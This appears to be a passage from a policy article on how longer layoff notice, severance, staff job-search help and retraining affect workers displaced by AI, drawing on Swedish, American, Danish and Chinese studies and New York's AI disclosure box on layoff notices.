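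Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues (2024), in *Mandatory notice and layoff, job search, and efficiency*, used this age limit as a natural experiment. People just under and just over 55 are alike in most respects, so a sudden change in outcomes at that age is probably due to the longer notice. The economists linked 2005–2016 layoff notices to records of jobs, pay and unemployment, and studied office workers aged 52 to 58. They found no sign that employers had timed notices to avoid the age limit.

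Not everyone over 55 qualified for the extra six months, and some workers took money instead. Average notice therefore rose by only 2.6 months.

| Outcome | Change for workers just over 55 |
|---|---|
| Notice received | 2.6 months longer, up from 6.7 |
| Time in the old job after notice | 1.3 months longer |
| Time until a new job | No clear change |
| Pay in the first new job | About 3 per cent higher |
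| Severance pay | Higher by about half a month's wage |
| Total earnings over two years | Higher by 1.6 months' wages |

Workers with longer notice started their new jobs at about the same time as workers with shorter notice, but they stayed longer in their old jobs and so spent less time out of work. More generous unemployment benefits, by contrast, usually delay the move to a new job.

The younger group lost 9.3 per cent of their pay when they changed employer, and the older group lost 6.1 per cent. About nine-tenths of this difference came from people who moved straight from one job to the next. The difference disappeared within two years, probably because workers with shorter notice had more reason to keep looking after they accepted a new job. Higher pay made up only 14 per cent of the total gain in earnings, less time without work made up 59 per cent, and severance made up the rest.

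The study also separated the effect of notice from that of severance pay. Workers under 55 got more severance when many of the colleagues leaving with them were over 55, because unions negotiated for the whole group. Each extra month of notice cut the time without work by 0.6 months over two years and raised pay in the new job by 1.7 per cent. Extra severance worth about a month's wage lengthened the time without work by 1.5 months and had no clear effect on later pay.

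People who accept money in place of notice may be less eager to look for work, so these figures may exaggerate how much severance delays a new job. In an earlier study of compulsory severance by the economist David Card and two co-authors, two months' pay lengthened the time without work by only about ten days. Severance helps people pay their rent while they search but, unlike notice, does not seem to help them find a job.

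One reason is that people search for work more effectively while still employed. Cederlöf and colleagues estimated that the same amount of searching was 12 to 29 per cent more likely to lead to a new job when the person searching still had a job.

### What longer notice costs employers

Employees who know they are leaving may work less hard and spend time applying for other jobs. To measure this, the economists compared revenue per worker at companies that made similar layoffs but gave different amounts of notice. They estimated that a worker's productivity fell by roughly a third, with a range of 28 to 46 per cent. Longer notice also kept some people in jobs that were no longer worth preserving, when they could have been earning money elsewhere.

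For each worker just over 55, the gain in production was worth 1.16 months' wages, excluding severance, which only moves money from the employer to the worker. Lower productivity cost 0.49 months' wages and delayed departures another 0.38, so the net gain was 0.29. The margin of error includes zero, so longer notice may have produced a modest gain or a small loss for the economy. The estimate also omits any effect on hiring, which could fall if longer notice makes layoffs more expensive.

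Notice could cost more when a company cuts jobs because of AI. The Swedish workers still did useful work during their notice. If AI agents can already answer every call, a company that keeps its call handlers for another month may get almost nothing for their wages. Notice given during a rollout can be much cheaper, because the company still needs people to check the AI's answers and take over when it fails. But employees may do this badly when they know they are helping to replace themselves.

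### The unticked box on New York's layoff notices

Layoff notices can also show governments how many jobs AI is displacing, but only if employers give honest reasons. New York's form has a box for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to a layoff. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none ticked the box, the National Law Review reported.

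AI may have played no part in most of these layoffs. But US employers blamed AI for 54,694 announced job cuts between January and November 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). That was about 5 per cent of all announced cuts. At the same rate, about eight of New York's filers would have ticked the box. A few large companies probably account for many of the cuts blamed on AI, so fewer than eight would be unsurprising, but zero suggests that some employers left out a reason they could have given.

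Employers have little to gain by ticking the box. A WIRED article, excerpted in Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*, mentioned that doing so could harm their reputation. It also suggested that they may leave the box unticked for a more innocent reason. Companies can take decades to reorganise around a new technology, so it is hard to trace a particular layoff to that technology.

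The original proposal would have required employers that cited AI to give the workers access to training, according to *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, an article from SHRM, an association of personnel managers. That requirement would have given employers another reason to leave the box blank. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

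In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a broader bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Annual reports could reveal hiring freezes, which layoff notices cannot. The sponsors were still urging the governor to sign the bill in August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Like Hawley and Warner's bill, it would still rely on companies' own judgement of AI's effects.

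### Why people who retrain may do better anyway

Retraining is harder to evaluate than notice because people usually choose whether to take a course, which creates selection bias. Those who enrol may be more energetic, healthier or better organised than those who don't, and might have found work without it.

Suppose 200 clerks lose their jobs. Of the 100 who are confident, 80 will find work within a year, compared with only 40 of the 100 who are discouraged. Suppose also that a training course attracts mostly confident people but makes no difference to anyone's chances of finding work.

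| | Took the course | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident clerks | 60 of 75 found work | 20 of 25 found work |
| Discouraged clerks | 10 of 25 found work | 30 of 75 found work |
| Total | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

The course did not help anyone find work, even though the training provider could truthfully advertise that 70 per cent of its students found work, against 50 per cent of other clerks. If officials had assigned places by lottery, each group would have contained about 50 confident and 50 discouraged clerks, and about 60 people in each would have found work.

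The opposite bias can make a useful course look worthless, for example if an employment office sends people on courses only after they have failed to find a job.

### A large American trial with a small difference in training

Random assignment removes this bias, and well before generative AI, the US Labor Department funded a trial of its two main programmes for job seekers. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the research firm Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 people at over 200 job centres to three groups. The first group could use every service, including funded training. The second could get help from staff but no programme-funded training for 15 months. The third could use only the basic services open to everyone.

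Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* found no significant difference in earnings or employment between people offered training and those offered only staff help. But the trial was a weak test of training, because many people without access to funded courses paid for training themselves or found other funding. Within 30 months, 50 per cent of the group with access had taken some kind of training, compared with 41 per cent of the group without it. If training raised earnings by $1,000 a quarter for the extra 9 per cent who enrolled, average earnings across the whole group would rise by only $90 a quarter, which is easy to miss.

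However, trainees in the trial gave up earnings while they studied, and the group offered training had not made up this loss by the end of the follow-up. Only 41 per cent of those who took a course for a specific occupation found a job in that occupation.

Staff help, which included individual advice, workshops and skills assessments, produced better results. In surveys, people offered this help reported earning about $7,100, or 20 per cent, more over 30 months than those with only basic services. Official records showed a smaller gain of about $3,300, or 7 per cent, over three years. These records leave out self-employment and some other work, but they don't depend on people's memories, so the smaller figure is probably safer. The benefits exceeded the costs in both sets of data. On average, people offered staff help received only 27 minutes more individual advice than those who were not.

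Many of these job seekers had less education or recent experience than the workers AI is likely to displace. About a quarter had not worked in the previous five years, and 77 per cent had no qualification beyond high school. Unemployment was also about 8 per cent when most of them joined the trial. An experienced accountant may need less help with applications but may find it harder to match their previous salary.

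### Courses built around one industry

Training has worked better when organisers start with jobs employers need to fill. In sector-based programmes, staff screen applicants, teach them the skills for a particular occupation and support them during the course and job search. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent after training. The gains persisted and came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations.

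The trial of WorkAdvance, one of these programmes, included four providers and 2,564 participants, according to MDRC, a research organisation that helped to evaluate it. In the first three years, earnings rose at only some providers and in only some years, so the design did not work equally well everywhere.

The trials screened applicants before assigning them to groups, so screening does not inflate the estimated gains. But a programme that accepts only applicants likely to finish may do little for people it would have rejected. Governments that want to train millions of people would have to find many more good providers and accept applicants with weaker prospects.

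### Retraining people from AI-exposed jobs

The most relevant study of AI and retraining, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), used American records to compare people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only job-search help. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Among trainees from jobs exposed to AI, the gain in earnings rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. One of the economists told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common of these jobs included customer-service representative, cashier and office clerk.

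Most of the increase came from workers moving into jobs less exposed to AI. Training in skills that complement AI contributed less. In an August 2025 version of the study, Hyman and colleagues found that people who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 per cent less than AI-exposed trainees as a whole. But in 25 to 40 per cent of occupations, trainees typically earned more after moving to jobs more exposed to AI, and legal workers such as paralegals ranked highest.

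This is evidence against sending most displaced workers on AI courses. It also complicates Shen Wei's advice to move people into occupations close to their old ones. A customer-service worker who becomes an office clerk can use much of their experience but may lose the new job to AI too.

Selection bias could explain part of the gains. The economists matched each trainee with someone who had left the same broad type of occupation and finished in the same year, and who was as similar as possible in age, education and other respects. The two groups had similar earnings before training, which is reassuring. Caseworkers decided who could train, and the economists treat some of those decisions as close to random. But a caseworker may notice that an applicant is unusually determined, which the records do not show.

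Training also worked best when employers were short of staff, perhaps because a certificate may help an applicant more when few others apply. But the earlier review by Card and colleagues, which covered more than 200 evaluations, found some evidence that employment programmes work better when unemployment is high. It is therefore hard to know how well training would work during large AI layoffs.

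Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, studied a much broader group and found less movement between occupations. They used about 23 million records of federal job services from 2017 onwards. Among participants with adequate data, 45 per cent returned to their old industry and 27 per cent to their old occupation. Only about 5 per cent of all participants received any retraining, so these figures mostly describe people who got less intensive help and don't rule out large gains for the few who retrained.

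The same study found the highest success rates in programmes led by employers, especially apprenticeships, which made up only 2 per cent of training in 2023–24. This fits the results of the sector-based trials, but apprentices are a highly selected group because an employer has already agreed to take them on. Older participants did worse, and the true gap may be larger because the analysis excluded people who left without finding work.

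### European and Chinese evidence

European studies show that classroom training can work, but often slowly. Card and colleagues reviewed training programmes, many of them European, and found that they typically had little effect in the first year and a larger one after two or three years. People need time to finish a course and advance in a new occupation, so a government that judges a programme after six months may close an effective one.

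Danish job centres assign people to caseworkers more or less at random, and some caseworkers use training more than others, which allowed Anders Humlum and two co-authors to estimate the effect of training. They found that classroom training raised employment by about 25 per cent two years after people lost their jobs. A simple comparison of people with and without training had made the courses look much worse, because those who took them had poorer prospects to begin with. The gains were greater for workers whose jobs could be moved abroad. Like many people displaced by AI, these workers often had to change occupation.

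Singapore's income support during training addresses the largest cost for the American trainees, their lost earnings. A clerk who receives half of their previous salary can afford a long course more easily than one who has to borrow. But the support makes each training place expensive, so it matters even more that the course leads to a job.

China ran huge retraining programmes after state companies began laying off tens of millions of people in the late 1990s. Benu Bidani and three co-authors compared trained and untrained workers and found that retraining helped people find jobs in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang, an industrial city in the north-east. Workers were not randomly assigned to retraining, so differences between the people who trained in each city may explain part of the result. Even so, the findings suggest that a national programme should not be judged by how many people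 it trains.

Fraud and easy exams make that number even less useful. Chinese authorities have prosecuted people who invented students or falsified attendance records to claim training subsidies. A school paid for each certificate can also legally make its exam easy. Officials who must report millions of training places have little reason to check the training closely.

Paying schools partly for each student who is still employed six months later would discourage both practices. But schools would then want to admit the confident clerks and turn away the discouraged ones. Officials could reduce this problem by paying more for older or long-unemployed students, or by allocating places on oversubscribed courses by lottery. A lottery would also help them test whether the courses worked.

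### If AI also reaches the new jobs

Retraining raised earnings in the past partly because it moved people to work that machines could not do, but the range of such work can change quickly. In measuring automation, Jacobs and Canedy counted a move to less routine work as progress, which made sense for the period they studied. But they also noted that such a move can increase a worker's exposure to AI. For example, a factory worker who retrained as a bookkeeper or web developer may no longer compete with robots but may now have to compete with AI agents.

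Even some of the best courses now face this problem. Per Scholas, one of the providers in the WorkAdvance trial, prepared people for entry-level jobs in computer support. AI agents can now handle many of the requests these staff used to answer. The evidence that sector-based courses work is still a reason to support students and to work with employers when choosing which jobs to train them for, but organisers may have to choose different jobs.

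Retraining also takes time. In the federal trial, the typical person who completed training enrolled about three months after joining and studied for five months. AI can improve considerably in those eight months, and employers may have stopped recruiting for the job by the end of the course. Apprenticeships reduce this risk because the student already has an employer, who also has a better idea than a college of which tasks people will still do.

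Workers could instead train for jobs less exposed to AI. Electricians, nurses and repair workers do physical tasks in varied places, which AI agents cannot do and robots still struggle with. But many courses lead to jobs that pay less than people's previous ones. Research that Jacobs and Canedy cite suggests about 40 per cent of participants in federal training go into low-wage support roles, such as nursing assistant, with few prospects of promotion.

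The number of people who retrain also matters. A few displaced clerks who train as electricians can fill existing vacancies, but if 100,000 do so at once, some will compete for the same jobs and wages may fall. Bruno Crépon and colleagues found this kind of competition in a large French trial, where some of the jobs that young graduates got through job-search help would otherwise have gone to other job seekers. The American trial of staff help and the Swedish study of notice could not detect this effect. Notice and retraining can fill vacancies faster, but they don't create many new ones.

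Most exposed workers in the United States may manage without a long retraining course. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* combines AI exposure with a measure of how well people could handle changing jobs. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million were better placed to change jobs than the median worker. About 3.3 million were both highly exposed and poorly placed. Governments could give these workers longer notice and more intensive help, which would cost much less than offering everyone a course. The estimate assumes that other jobs are available, so it applies less to a future in which AI displaces people from many occupations at once.

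Wage insurance may suit people who can find only lower-paid work. It temporarily tops up their wages in the new job, so they can learn at work without losing as much income. It does not require officials to predict which skills will remain useful. Recent research on an American scheme for workers displaced by trade, also cited by Jacobs and Canedy, suggests that wage insurance can get people back to work sooner and raise their total earnings over the long term.

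### What this means for China's buffer period

The Swedish results support giving people months rather than days to look for work, but they do not identify an ideal length. They measure the effect of raising average notice from about seven months to nine, so they cannot show how much the first or second month helps. Workers lawfully dismissed for economic reasons in China usually get 30 days' notice already, so a one-month buffer period would add little for them. It would also be far too short for a typical five-month course.

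Suppose the customer-service centre gives its 120 workers an extra month of notice. Each earns 6,000 yuan a month, and the AI agents could already do all their work. In Sweden, people stayed for only about half of the extra notice, so on that pattern the company would pay about 360,000 yuan in additional wages. If the extra month also had the same effect as in Sweden, the workers would together avoid 72 months without work, worth 432,000 yuan in pay. Younger call-centre staff would probably gain less, because they may find new jobs faster than Swedes in their fifties.

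The calculation depends on people being free to leave early. A Chinese employee who resigns usually loses any severance, so someone who finds a job in the second week of the buffer period may have to choose between taking it and staying to collect severance. The company could solve this by agreeing in writing to pay severance to anyone who leaves during the period. It would also save the wages it would have paid that person for the remaining weeks.

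The content of a notice matters as much as its timing. In the Swedish data, about 10 per cent of employees were normally looking for another job. The share rose when their employer first reported a planned layoff and reached about 30 per cent once they received individual notice. The guidelines leave companies free to announce only that AI is coming, which would therefore be a poor substitute for telling each worker when their job will end.

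The buffer period would also be a good time for employment offices to offer individual help, because workers are easier to reach while they still come to work. The American trial suggests that a modest amount of advice can pay for itself. Long courses make more sense for workers who have little chance of finding similar work, preferably when an employer is ready to hire them at the end.

Officials should be careful about making the buffer period depend on AI. The guidelines ask for notice when a company deploys AI on a large scale, but New York's experience suggests that companies will often give another reason for layoffs if naming AI brings extra duties or bad publicity. A rule based on the number of jobs lost would be harder to avoid. It would also cover workers who lose their jobs because a competitor uses AI, even when their own employer has no AI project to report.
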